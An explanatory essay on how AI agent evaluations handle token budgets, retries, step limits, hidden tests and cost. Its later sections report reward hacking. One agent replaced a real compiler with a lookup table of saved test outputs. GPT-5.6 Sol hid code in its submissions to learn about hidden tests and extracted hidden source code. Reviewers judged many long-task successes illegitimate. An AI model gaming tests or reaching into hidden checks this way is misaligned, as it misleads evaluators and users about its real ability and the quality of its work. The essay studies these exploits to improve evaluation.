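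The HealthBench figure is much weaker evidence. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the grader's errors cancel out, but, as with repeated submissions, taking the best of several noisy scores tends to select one that is too high. Suppose an answer deserves 25% of the points and needs 38% to pass. With normally distributed errors of about 24 percentage points, the typical size for this grader, it would have about a 29% chance of passing by mistake. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one of ten such answers passed would be 97%. Shared errors make the true inflation smaller, but some of the 28-point gain is probably noise.

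Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, the three newest models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) all scored lower with ten runs than with one, and so did Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench. These models evidently use the later part of a long run well enough that cutting it off lowers the score more than nine extra attempts raise it. The trend is in the same direction on all five benchmarks and is strongest on Terminal-Bench, where the newer model had the smaller gain in 13 of the 15 pairs of models. With only six models, a trend at least that strong, in either direction, would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The five benchmarks share the same models, so they aren't independent confirmations of the trend.

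In all of these comparisons, the agent could submit repeatedly within each run. The results therefore don't show how ten ordinary single-run evaluations would compare with one long run. In an ordinary evaluation, a single wrong submission ends the run, so fresh starts would probably help more.

### Step limits and reinforcement learning

A limit on run length can also change which model looks better. Zhu and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with Pass@(K,T), which sets both the number of runs (K) and the steps allowed in each (T). They compared small open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on a coding benchmark, with eight runs per task and a full limit of ten steps.

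| Version of the model | 25% of the steps | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 42.8% | 51.6% | 54.6% | 56.8% |
| After training with the full limit | 31.5% | 54.5% | 60.8% | 66.5% |
| After training with varied limits | 45.5% | 59.8% | 64.6% | 66.8% |

Standard training raised the score by almost 10 points with the full step limit but lowered it by 11 with a quarter of the steps. On the other three benchmarks, the trained model was also worse at the tightest limit, though only slightly, and better at every other limit. An evaluator who tested only at the tightest limit would conclude that training had damaged the model.

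This seems to be because training mainly improved recovery from mistakes. Zhu and colleagues compared single actions by the two versions of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, in identical situations. On the coding benchmark, the trained version chose the better action in only 46.8% of cases, but this rose to 67.3% when the researchers first inserted an error. Recovery takes extra steps, so a tight limit removes most of the benefit.

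When each run had enough steps, the trained model stayed ahead as the number of runs increased, so extra runs didn't make up for the missing training. Varying the step limit during training and telling the model how many steps it had left removed most of the weakness at tight limits without lowering the full-length score. An agent can therefore learn to adapt to a budget if it is told what the budget is.

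The table doesn't show how best to divide a fixed number of steps, because Zhu and colleagues kept the number of runs at eight and let the total grow with T. Testing that would require comparing, for example, eight runs of five steps with four runs of ten. The results suggest that developers' increasing use of reinforcement learning may be one reason newer frontier models gain more from long runs. But these experiments used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested.

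### From 25% to one point on the same software tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. But the institute's paper by McFadyen and colleagues reports that going beyond typical budgets added 1.3 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro.

The two figures are measured from different starting budgets. Published tests on these benchmarks limit time or steps instead of tokens, so the researchers used their own runs to convert the limits to tokens. Terminal-Bench allows between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours, depending on the task, or about 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens. SWE-Bench Pro tests allow 50 to 250 steps, or about 0.5 to 16 million tokens. The paper measures gains from the upper end of each range, which excludes what the agents gained below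 it. The 25% figure is measured from near the lower end.

For Terminal-Bench, the lower end is closer to ordinary practice because the median time limit is only 15 minutes. AISI does not specify whether its 25% gain is relative or in percentage points. If the gain were the same on both benchmarks, the Terminal-Bench score at 1 million tokens would be about 53% for a relative gain or 41% for a percentage-point gain, compared with 65.7% at 10 million.

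The small gain on Terminal-Bench was also measured over a budget increase of only 37%, from 7.3 to 10 million tokens. The last column below shows the gain each result implies for a tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (upper end) | Largest budget tested | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
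| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

All six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, while scores on SWE-Bench Pro had almost stopped rising. Both benchmarks test software tasks, so that category is too broad for a general rule about token budgets. The averages also hide large differences between models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving.

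Newer models gained at large budgets mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. To measure whether models solved harder tasks, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two runs, which excludes single lucky successes. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all five benchmarks and on a set of cybersecurity exercises. Token savings were less consistent, with no significant improvement on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

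### Why a cap shortens the time horizon

A token cap affects time horizons more than average scores because it stops the longest tasks first. Suppose an agent needs at least a million tokens for every hour a task takes a person, and the evaluator allows 2.5 million. The agent can make a full attempt at a one-hour task, but it can't finish a four-hour task however capable it is. When the evaluator fits a curve to the results, those failures count as inability, which lowers the estimated horizon.

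The same cap also makes progress look slower. If an older model can handle one-hour tasks and a newer one can handle ten-hour tasks, the measured horizon grows tenfold with unlimited tokens. With the cap, the older model still reaches one hour but the newer one can't get past two and a half, so the measured growth is at most 2.5-fold.

AISI found this pattern in its own cybersecurity exercises. It uses an 80% horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds four times in five, and counts a success only if the agent finished within the token cap. For the best recent models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. For models released over the past year, the upward trend in the horizon was about 60% steeper at the higher cap. AISI had previously estimated,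 with the 2.5 million cap, that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. A 60% steeper trend would mean doubling in about 2.9 months, although the two estimates cover different periods.

The horizon grew about sevenfold while the token budget grew twentyfold, so tokens were not the only limit on these agents. If they had been, and the tokens needed for a task rose in proportion to the time it takes a human, the horizon would also have grown twentyfold.

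The assumption that longer tasks need more tokens is well supported in the two fields where the institute tested it. For each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 cybersecurity exercises, its researchers found the fewest tokens with which any agent had succeeded. This minimum was higher for tasks that take people longer, so wasteful runs alone don't explain the extra tokens. Agents solved one exercise, which takes an expert about 20 hours, only when they had at least 30 million tokens. However, such data can include only tasks that some agent completed within its budget. Leaving out long tasks that need more tokens than anyone has allowed could make the relationship look less steep than it is.

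AISI's rule of thumb is that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures are very rough. The institute also describes the relationship as a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1. Even with an exponent of 1, a 40-hour week would take only 2,400 times as many tokens as a minute, while going from thousands to billions is a millionfold increase.

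The token budget's large effect on cybersecurity horizons may not apply to METR's horizon estimates. When METR quadrupled Claude Code's token limit, the preliminary estimate barely changed. But that test used Opus 4.5, and newer models attempting much longer tasks may need more tokens.

### Rebuilding whole programs

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR and released in June 2026, is designed for very large budgets. The agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original with any input, and it has the documentation and some example tests. The 25 programs include data tools, interpreters and biology software. A solution counts only if its output matches the original's exactly on every test, and on average 34% of the tests are hidden from the agent.

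The protocol is a single-run evaluation that gives the agent many chances to correct its own mistakes. Epoch AI uses a simple ReAct harness and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. The agent can run the visible tests at any time without ending its run, so it can find many of its mistakes without a verdict from the evaluator. For the public leaderboard, each agent makes three runs per task, each limited to 10 billion tokens and seven days, and the score is the average success rate. Most runs for the original paper were limited to 1 billion tokens, with no time limit.

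The clearest result involves gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so they fail under the strict rule, although Epoch AI considers them near-perfect. If the same spending had been split across ten runs, each would have started from scratch with about $25 and an hour and a half, and probably none would have produced a complete program.

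Another run, on one of the largest programs, lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. The leaderboard's seven-day limit would have stopped it 12 days earlier. Even benchmarks built for long tasks need a cutoff, and changing it can change the score.

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 56%, but that every model failed the most complex tasks. Epoch AI had written in April that agents were still making progress on harder tasks when their tokens ran out, according to the summary reproduced in axisofordinary's newsletter *Links for 2026-04-12* (2026). Epoch AI thought Opus 4.6 would plausibly rebuild Pkl, a programming language, with a larger budget. Progress at the cutoff is a good reason to test a larger budget, but it doesn't guarantee the agent will finish.

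The programs are public, so the models may have seen their source code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on others that did. Memorisation therefore can't explain all the successes, but it may have helped agents achieve some of them with fewer tokens.

### When the longest runs fail more often

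*SWE-Marathon* appears to contradict the case for larger budgets, because runs that used more tokens did not pass more often. Desai and colleagues gave agents 20 software projects that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, such as building a C compiler or a chat service. They tested 13 combinations of model and harness, with five runs per task and time limits of 2 to 10 hours. No combination passed more than 30% of its runs. The average run used 27.2 million tokens and the longest used 877 million.

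Task difficulty alone could produce this result, because agents use more tokens on harder tasks and fail them more often. Desai and colleagues tested this by ranking the runs within each task by token use and then combining the results across tasks. Runs in the lowest fifth by token use passed 11.3% of the time, and runs in the highest fifth passed 8.3%. Each group contains the same mix of tasks, so task difficulty can't explain the gap.

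Chance can explain the difference. If all 1,300 runs are included, each group has about 260 runs, with roughly 29 successes in one and 22 in the other. That difference is only about 1.2 times its standard error. The data therefore show no sign that long runs did better, and are only weak evidence that they did worse.

The groups also differ in their models and harnesses. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per run in Terminus 2, a general-purpose harness, and 4.8 million in Codex. Opus 4.7 used a median of 4.4 million in Terminus 2 and 21.9 million in Claude Code. Ranking runs by tokens therefore partly sorts them by harness.

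The more basic problem is that token use depends on how well a run is going. An agent that finds a good solution after 3 million tokens submits it and stops, while one that is stuck carries on, perhaps until the time limit. Short runs would then pass more often even if extra tokens did no harm, and cutting every run off at 3 million would not add any successes. On one task, converting a robotics program from one machine-learning library to another, successful runs used a median of 2.2 million tokens and failed runs 9.0 million. On another, matching biological networks, the medians were almost equal, at 18.5 and 19.5 million. Desai and colleagues would have had to give the same agents different token limits to measure the effect of a larger budget.

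By AISI's rule of thumb, most of these runs were far too short. Every project represents at least a week of human work, which should take billions of tokens, but the median run used 7.6 million. The rule can be badly wrong, though, since agents completed the robotics task with a tiny fraction of the predicted tokens.

Other results suggest that agents in long runs often waste tokens. In Terminus 2, 32% of tool calls repeated an earlier call exactly, and one run made 877 identical calls in a row. In Claude Code, the success rate fell from 41.9% to 3.2% as the longest stretch of identical calls increased. None of the 71 scored Terminus 2 runs with a summarised conversation passed, compared with 8.9% of those without one. Here too, the runs that needed a summary had already gone on for a long time. Summarising doesn't by itself make a run fail, because *MirrorCode* agents use summaries, and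 the poem-writing agents improved when their harness summarised the conversation.

Desai and colleagues also analysed 526 failures on half the tasks. In 31% of them, the agent ran out of time, and a larger budget would be most likely to help in these cases. In most of the rest, the agent submitted faulty work or stopped too early. In one run, Opus 4.7 built a C compiler that passed 778 of the 780 visible tests, submitted it without fixing the last two failures, and scored zero. A higher limit alone would not have changed the score, because the agent chose to stop. A retry might have, since only two known faults remained, whereas a new run would have had to build the compiler again.

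## Guessing and test gaming when agents can retry

If a retry had let the agent fix the last two faults in its C compiler, the higher score would have reflected a better compiler. But retries can also raise a score without improving the work. An agent that learns its answer is wrong can guess again, or change its program just enough to pass the test.

### Guessing with four options

Suppose an agent guesses at random on a question with four options, learns after each submission whether it was right, and never repeats an option. It succeeds 25% of the time with one submission, 50% with two, 75% with three and 100% with four.

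An agent that knows some of the answers gains less. If it knows a share a of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score with k submissions and n options is

score = a + (1 − a) × k / n

Suppose a test has four options per question, and a model that can't work out an answer guesses without repeating an option. A model that can answer 80% of the questions without guessing scores 85% on average with one submission per question and 95% with three. A model that can answer 20% scores 40% with one and 80% with three. Retries therefore shrink the gap between the two models from 45 points to 15, although neither can answer more questions without guessing than before.

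Repeated guessing can raise an agent's score even without verdicts if the evaluator counts the best submission. On a four-option question, an agent that submits A, B and C in turn has a 75% chance of including the right answer. If only the last submission counts and the agent gets no feedback, its chance stays at 25%. McFadyen and colleagues counted any right submission, so they had good reason to drop the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

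Guessing matters much less when there are many possible answers. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, three blind guesses succeed 0.3% of the time.

Some models also make poor use of extra guesses. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applied scoring rules from school and university exams to 31 models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. One rule let models keep answering until they were right. The stronger GPT models readily changed an answer after learning that it was wrong, but the weaker ones often didn't. A weak model may therefore not guess again, even though it has more to gain from guessing.

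### Multiple choice in OmicsBench

Shaked and Nagisetty noticed this kind of guessing on the 177 multiple-choice subtasks among the 662 in OmicsBench. They saw it as a sign of reward hacking (raising the measured score without achieving the goal behind it) and excluded those subtasks from their analysis of retries. They call the observation anecdotal and did not count how often it happened.

A rough calculation suggests that this caution was justified. Suppose all 177 subtasks had four options and agents knew half the answers. Two retries would raise the score on these subtasks by 0.25 through guessing alone. Because they make up 27% of the benchmark, the average over all subtasks would rise by almost 0.07, more than half of the gain of 0.09 to 0.13 that retries produced. The true contribution could be smaller, since some subtasks require every correct item on a list, which is harder to guess.

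Leaving out the multiple-choice subtasks doesn't fully remove the problem. Shaked and Nagisetty point out that an agent could loosen a statistical threshold until its list of genes passes, or resubmit small variants of a failed answer. They don't know how much of the remaining gain came from this. Their software can also show the agent its exact score instead of only that it failed. That would make passing by trial and error easier, because the agent could add one gene at a time and see whether the score went up.

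### Visible and hidden tests

A program is much harder to guess than a multiple-choice answer, but an agent can fit its code to the tests it sees. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark that measures how far results on visible tests overstate a program's quality. Each of its 30 tasks asks an agent to build a program from a written specification. The reference solutions range from a 1,500-line parser for a common data format to a 110,000-line operating-system kernel.

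Each task has visible tests, which check one feature at a time, and hidden tests, which check the same features in combination. The agent can run the visible tests, improve its code and run them again over many rounds, but it never sees the hidden tests. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group the results and filter the groups. A hidden test may combine all three in one query. The specification requires such combinations, and the reference solution passes both sets of tests.

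The benchmark's main measure is

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and the grouping code could not find the columns the join had produced.

The gap tends to be larger for larger programs. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grows by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the reference solution's lines of code, or about 50 points between the smallest task and the largest. Program size explains only about a fifth of the variation.

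Thinner testing may explain part of this growth. Tasks with under 10,000 lines have 53 visible tests on average and those with over 25,000 lines have 54, although the larger programs are about nine times as long. The small programs have one visible test for roughly every 100 lines, and the large ones have one for every 840. Zhao and colleagues also point out that possible interactions between features multiply faster than tests for single features. They could separate the two effects by giving the large programs more visible tests of the same kind.

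Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap reward hacking, which is too broad. The hidden tests are harder, so an agent that honestly tries and fails to make the features work together produces the same gap as one that games the tests. The researchers inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most failures resembled the database example. A small gap can also be misleading, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero, so the hidden score is a better guide to whether the program works.

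The clearest exploit came from OpenAI's Codex on the C compiler task. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up each program in the table and reproduced the saved output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The harness selected the lookup version because it had the higher visible score, so the user would have got a better compiler if the run had stopped earlier.

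More rounds of work did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings they widened it. An earlier study by the same team found a similar pattern when agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. The agents could time each program on its own, and the researchers then timed a complete training job that used it. The share of programs that ran faster on their own was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share that sped up the training job at the 10th round, and 57.8 points higher by the 100th. Some of this difference may not be gaming, because a real improvement to a small program may not measurably speed up a long job.

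### Cheating on METR's longest tasks

METR's agents do not normally get repeated verdicts from the evaluator, but they can still game a test. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), reviewers found that agents had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated in some of the apparently successful runs on its long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing METR's risk report of May 2026, says that reviewers judged at least 16% of the successes illegitimate on tasks that take people more than eight hours. This figure is a minimum because reviewers may miss some cheating.

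Illegitimate successes can substantially inflate a measured horizon. If an agent appears to succeed on half of the tasks of some length but 16% of those successes are illegitimate, its true success rate is 42%. Suppose again that success falls from 80% to 50% when tasks become five times longer, and that the whole curve shifts by the same amount. An apparent horizon of 12 hours falls to about 8. Metavert concludes that reward hacking inflates the long-task end of the curve, which is true of the raw scores. However, METR's standard method counts detected cheating as failure, so only cheating that reviewers miss inflates its published horizons.

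How cheating was scored affected GPT-5.6 Sol's result more than anything else. METR (2026) tested the model in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct harness. The table gives the model's 50% horizon under three scoring rules.

| Treatment of cheating | Horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
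| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. It also probably makes the model look better than it is, if the model tends to cheat where it would otherwise fail.

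One of the exploits depended on multiple submissions. In its intermediate submissions, the model hid code that revealed information about the task's hidden tests, which it could use in later submissions. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. Hidden tests only work if the agent can't access them, and each submission that runs on the same machine as the tests gives it a chance to do so.

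### What the remedies cost

Hidden tests are the most direct remedy, but someone has to write and check a second set. They can also be unfair. *EvilGenie* (2025) examined 154 hard programming problems and identified nine where the tests accepted only one of several valid outputs or contradicted the problem description. An agent that can see the tests can find out which output they accept, but if the tests are hidden, it may fail with a correct answer.

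An evaluator who also wants to give feedback needs separate tests for feedback and scoring. If an agent learns which hidden tests it failed and can then resubmit, those tests are in effect visible. The drawback of separate tests is that the feedback may not cover what the final score measures. Zhao and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by adding combinations of features to the visible tests. On one database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but on the C compiler it grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed. The database result is also uncertain, because the task has only 11 hidden tests and the improvement amounts to about three of them.

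Limiting submissions reduces guessing but also stops agents from correcting real mistakes. A limit of three would have preserved most of the gain from feedback on SWE-Bench Pro, but on Humanity's Last Exam agents needed 13 submissions to reach 90% of the gain. On a question with four options, even a limit of two doubles the score an agent can expect from guessing. The limit therefore has to depend on how many plausible answers a task has.

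Another option is to allow retries but give less credit for later ones. Under the "answer until correct" rule in *Check The Scoreboard*, a right answer on a four-option question earns 1 point at the first submission, 2/3 at the second, 1/3 at the third and nothing at the fourth. A guesser still averages half a point. Subtracting a further 1/3 of a point for every wrong submission would reduce that average to zero, with scores of 1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1 for success on the first to fourth submissions. This is fairer than a fixed limit if each wrong answer causes real harm, but it also penalises an agent that makes an honest mistake and corrects it. "Answer until correct" was also the most expensive rule tested, because the models had to answer repeatedly.

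Reading transcripts, the records of what an agent did, can reveal exploits that the test writers did not anticipate. METR flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review each flagged run. This review is only part of a complete evaluation, which typically takes at least one to two weeks. Relying on a language model alone takes less work but is less dependable. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark in which GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the hacks, though they also cite *EvilGenie* as evidence that model judges detect reward hacking better than hidden tests do.

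Asking the agent to review its own work for signs of gaming takes even fewer resources, but the results were inconsistent. In the study of graphics-chip programs, a review after each improvement lowered the rate of reward hacking from 78.5% to 59.1%. On a second set of problems, the same kind of review raised it from 44.1% to 64.8%.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes several checks used in training a coding model, most of which evaluators could use too. The developers ran each patch in a separate environment so that the agent couldn't tamper with the scoring software, and they deleted any project history that contained the solution. A model then reviewed only the patches that had passed, and those it identified as hacks earned no reward. To avoid grading the agent unfairly because of bad tests, other models looked for similar patches with different grades and for hidden tests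 that relied on unsupported assumptions.

### Real workers also have tests

One reasonable objection to these restrictions is that programmers run tests and resubmit until they pass, so agents should be allowed to as well. McFadyen and colleagues think correctness feedback is most realistic where an outside check already exists, such as running code or verifying a formal proof, and less realistic for open-ended expert questions.

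The objection is strongest when passing the check is the whole goal. If a proof checker accepts a proof of the right statement on the fiftieth submission, the proof is as valid as if it had passed on the first. Whether the agent found it by insight or by trial and error affects only the cost of the run.

Ordinary software tests cover only some of the ways people will use a program. Anthropic's C compiler, a 186,000-line program written by Claude Opus 4.6, passed a suite of more than 900 programs that developers use to test real compilers. When Zhao and colleagues ran it on *SpecBench*, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It handled valid programs well but also accepted many invalid ones, such as a program that passes three values to a function that takes two. The original suite did not test for this. The compiler had not been tuned to *SpecBench*, so the 14.5-point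 gap reflects cases missing from the tests used to build it, which could mislead a human team in the same way.

The comparison with real workers therefore justifies giving agents visible tests and retries, but not scoring them on the same tests. A programmer could also pass the visible tests by saving the expected outputs in a table, but the compiler would then fail when a customer used it on a new program.

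How realistic the retries are also depends on the consequences of a wrong answer. A programmer can run a failing test a hundred times and do little harm. A doctor choosing among four diagnoses may learn that the first was wrong only after treating the patient for it. A benchmark that gives full credit for the third diagnosis leaves out the harm from the earlier wrong treatments.

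## How evaluators choose and report an elicitation method

Whether a benchmark should give an agent credit for a diagnosis it gets right on the third try depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Safety evaluators want to know what a determined user could get out of a model, given money, patience and a way to check the results. Evaluators comparing products want to know what a customer gets on the first try. Forecasters need a measure that stays the same for years, so that a change in the score reflects a change in the models and not in the test.

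### Three scores from one experiment

McFadyen and colleagues' runs on Humanity's Last Exam can be used to answer all three questions, and the resulting scores are very different. Each figure below is an average over the same six models and 100 exam questions. The first two are calculated from the published gains.

| Purpose | Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Product comparison | Only the first submission counts | about 24% |
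| Forecast | One run, with any right submission inside the usual budget of 64,000 tokens | about 30% |
| Safety assessment | Ten runs share 5 million tokens, and one right submission is enough | 61% |

The 61% figure is a fair estimate of the risk only if the user can recognise a right answer; otherwise, 24% is a closer estimate.

Safety assessors also need to decide which user they have in mind. McFadyen and colleagues note that scores at large budgets show what a well-funded group could achieve, while scores at small budgets show how accessible a capability is to everyone else. In guidelines published in March 2024, METR (2024) told evaluators to use the best-performing version of the model and harness, or to justify their choice. A product comparison might instead use the harness and settings that customers get. *AI Agents That Matter* argues that benchmarks have confused the needs of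 model developers with those of companies that build products on the models, which makes it hard to tell which agent suits a particular application.

Forecasters can distort a trend even when they keep the evaluation protocol constant. A small token cap made the growth in AISI's cybersecurity horizons look slower, so a forecaster who keeps such a cap for years will increasingly understate progress. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets over a wide range. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* made separate forecasts based on the highest publicly reported scores, but had to leave out RE-Bench because nobody had published such scores for it.

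### From a checklist to a curve

In July 2025 AISI published a summary of its practice, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Its researchers set a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a pilot and guard against test data leaking into the tuning. They look for gross failures, such as an agent that misuses its tools, and they record techniques that didn't work so that colleagues don't repeat them. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would have.

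An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the original airline tasks in *τ-bench*, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). An evaluator who overlooked this baseline might take a score of 45% as a sign of considerable skill.

AISI later advised replacing the single score with a curve of performance against computation. It now tests models at several budgets and reports how many tasks they can solve, and how reliably, at each one. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether the number of tasks a model can solve has stopped rising as the budget grows. A low score is much better evidence of inability when the model was tested above that budget than below it.

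A curve is harder to use in a headline or a safety threshold, and there are many ways to reduce it to one number. In July 2026 METR published a note that compares them, mostly without recommending one over another. Four of its metrics are:

| Metric | When it stops being useful |
|---|---|
| Score at a fixed cost | Scores are still rising at that cost |
| Score where the curve levels off | The curve never levels off |
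| Cost of reaching a fixed score | The agent can't reach that score |
| The largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person with the same budget | The agent does better at every budget |

METR also points out that a deliberately small budget can still distinguish between models when a large one would let them all solve nearly every task.

Another metric in the note, which METR takes from work by Erol and colleagues, is the expected cost of one success:

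cost per success = cost per run / chance of success

Cost per solved task suits a buyer who can check results and start a new run after a failure. Hugging Face gives costs for two agents on Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 web tasks. Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 solved 40% of them for $1,577, and SeeAct with GPT-5 solved 42% for $171. That is about $13 per solved task for Browser-Use and $1.36 for SeeAct, a difference that doesn't show in the accuracy figures.

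METR recommends explaining the budget and the scoring rule to agents and to the people they are compared with, because an agent may plan its work around the limit it expects.

### Estimating successes too rare to see

For a dangerous task, even a success rate of one in a thousand may matter, but an evaluator would need about a thousand full runs to see a single success. In 2024 Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate such low rates from fewer runs. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) explains both and tests their accuracy.

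The first method divides the task into milestones that the agent must pass in order. The evaluator starts the agent at each milestone as if it had already completed the earlier ones, measures its success rate there, and multiplies the rates to estimate its success rate on the whole task. If an agent passes each of three milestones 10% of the time, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. A hundred short runs at each milestone would produce about ten successes per milestone, which is enough for a rough estimate.

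The second method is for agents that get stuck even on a milestone. At every step the model proposes several actions, and the software ranks them by the probability the model gave them. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first one that would make progress. The method then charges for this help. Choosing the action in position i costs log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of information, and the estimated chance of success without help is the product of

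1 / (i(i + 1))

over all the steps. The fractions for positions 1, 2, 3 and so on are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. Suppose the expert picks positions 1, 1, 3 and 2 in a four-step task. The estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6, or 1 in 288, and the total charge is about 8.2 bits.

The flaw is in the first fraction, which halves the estimate even when the model's top-ranked action is right. An agent that needed no help to do ten routine steps perfectly would still get an estimate of 1 in 1,024.

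Højmark and colleagues compared both methods with actual success rates on ten tasks, mostly using GPT-4o. They made 100 full runs of each task and 100 runs per milestone. When they counted a full run as a success only if it passed every milestone in order, the true rate lay outside the milestone method's 97.5% confidence interval on only one task. When they judged runs by the final answer alone, as a real user would, it lay outside the interval on seven. The milestone method consistently underestimated the success rate because agents often reached the answer by a route that skipped or reordered the milestones. The expert method underestimated more severely, and its estimates had little relation to the true rates. These underestimates are dangerous in a safety assessment because they make agents appear less capable than they are.

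Retries add another difficulty. On one of DeepMind's tasks, which had four milestones, two Gemini models failed every milestone in all ten unguided runs. DeepMind reported an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of success, but only for one full run. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked how many tries an agent could have before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, counting each try at a milestone separately. An agent with an 8.8% chance at each milestone would still fail forty times in a row 2.5% of the time, so the test can't rule out an agent that good.

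If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it must pass four milestones in a row, and the record supports the 1% limit for up to 185 tries. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and the record supports the limit for just ten tries. The forty failures are therefore much more reassuring about a break-in where any mistake triggers a lockout than about a program that the agent can save and return to. Both figures assume that the agent never has a better chance in real use than it had in the test and that no other route to the goal exists. Højmark and colleagues' results give good reason to doubt the second assumption.

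### The case against heavy elicitation

Cost is the most practical objection. Testing one agent on GAIA costs up to $2,829, according to Hugging Face. PaperBench, which asks an agent to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 per agent, so testing six models three times each would cost around $170,000. Repeating the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* runs eight times to measure reliability would raise their cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Few universities or journalists can pay this, and Hugging Face worries that only the companies that build the models will be able to test them properly.

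Spending more doesn't reliably produce a higher score. One agent scored 28.5% on GAIA for $2,828, while another scored 57.6% for $1,686. In a separate comparison, the agent configuration changed the cost of identical tasks by a factor of 33.

Evaluators can cut costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5, and largely preserve the ranking of agents, by keeping only tasks that past agents solved 30–70% of the time. This is sensible for comparing products, but it removes the hardest tasks, which often matter most to safety assessors. Publishing complete run records would help with both purposes, since other teams could rescore old runs instead of paying for new ones. AISI is also working on ways to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs, which would matter more than task filtering or published records if they prove accurate.

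A second objection is that tuning makes scores hard to compare. If an evaluator spends three weeks on one model's harness and an afternoon on another's, the gap between their scores partly reflects the evaluator's effort. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies formerly known as the network of AI safety institutes, says that scoring should always be the same for every model. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its ability. The guidance formally excludes agent evaluations but notes that many of the practices apply to them.

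Evaluators also have to agree on what agents may do, such as whether they may search the web for a solution. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of official US practices that covers agents as well as models. In separate advice on cheating, NIST suggests that each benchmark have standard rules about what agents may do. An evaluator with enough resources could publish two scores per model, one from a common harness and one from the best harness found.

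The objection I find hardest to answer with money is tuning to the test.

Suppose an evaluator tries 20 harnesses on 25 tasks, and each harness has a true success rate of 50%. If their results vary independently, the best of the 20 will score about 69% on average by luck alone. NAAIMES calls tuning and reporting on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for one final test.

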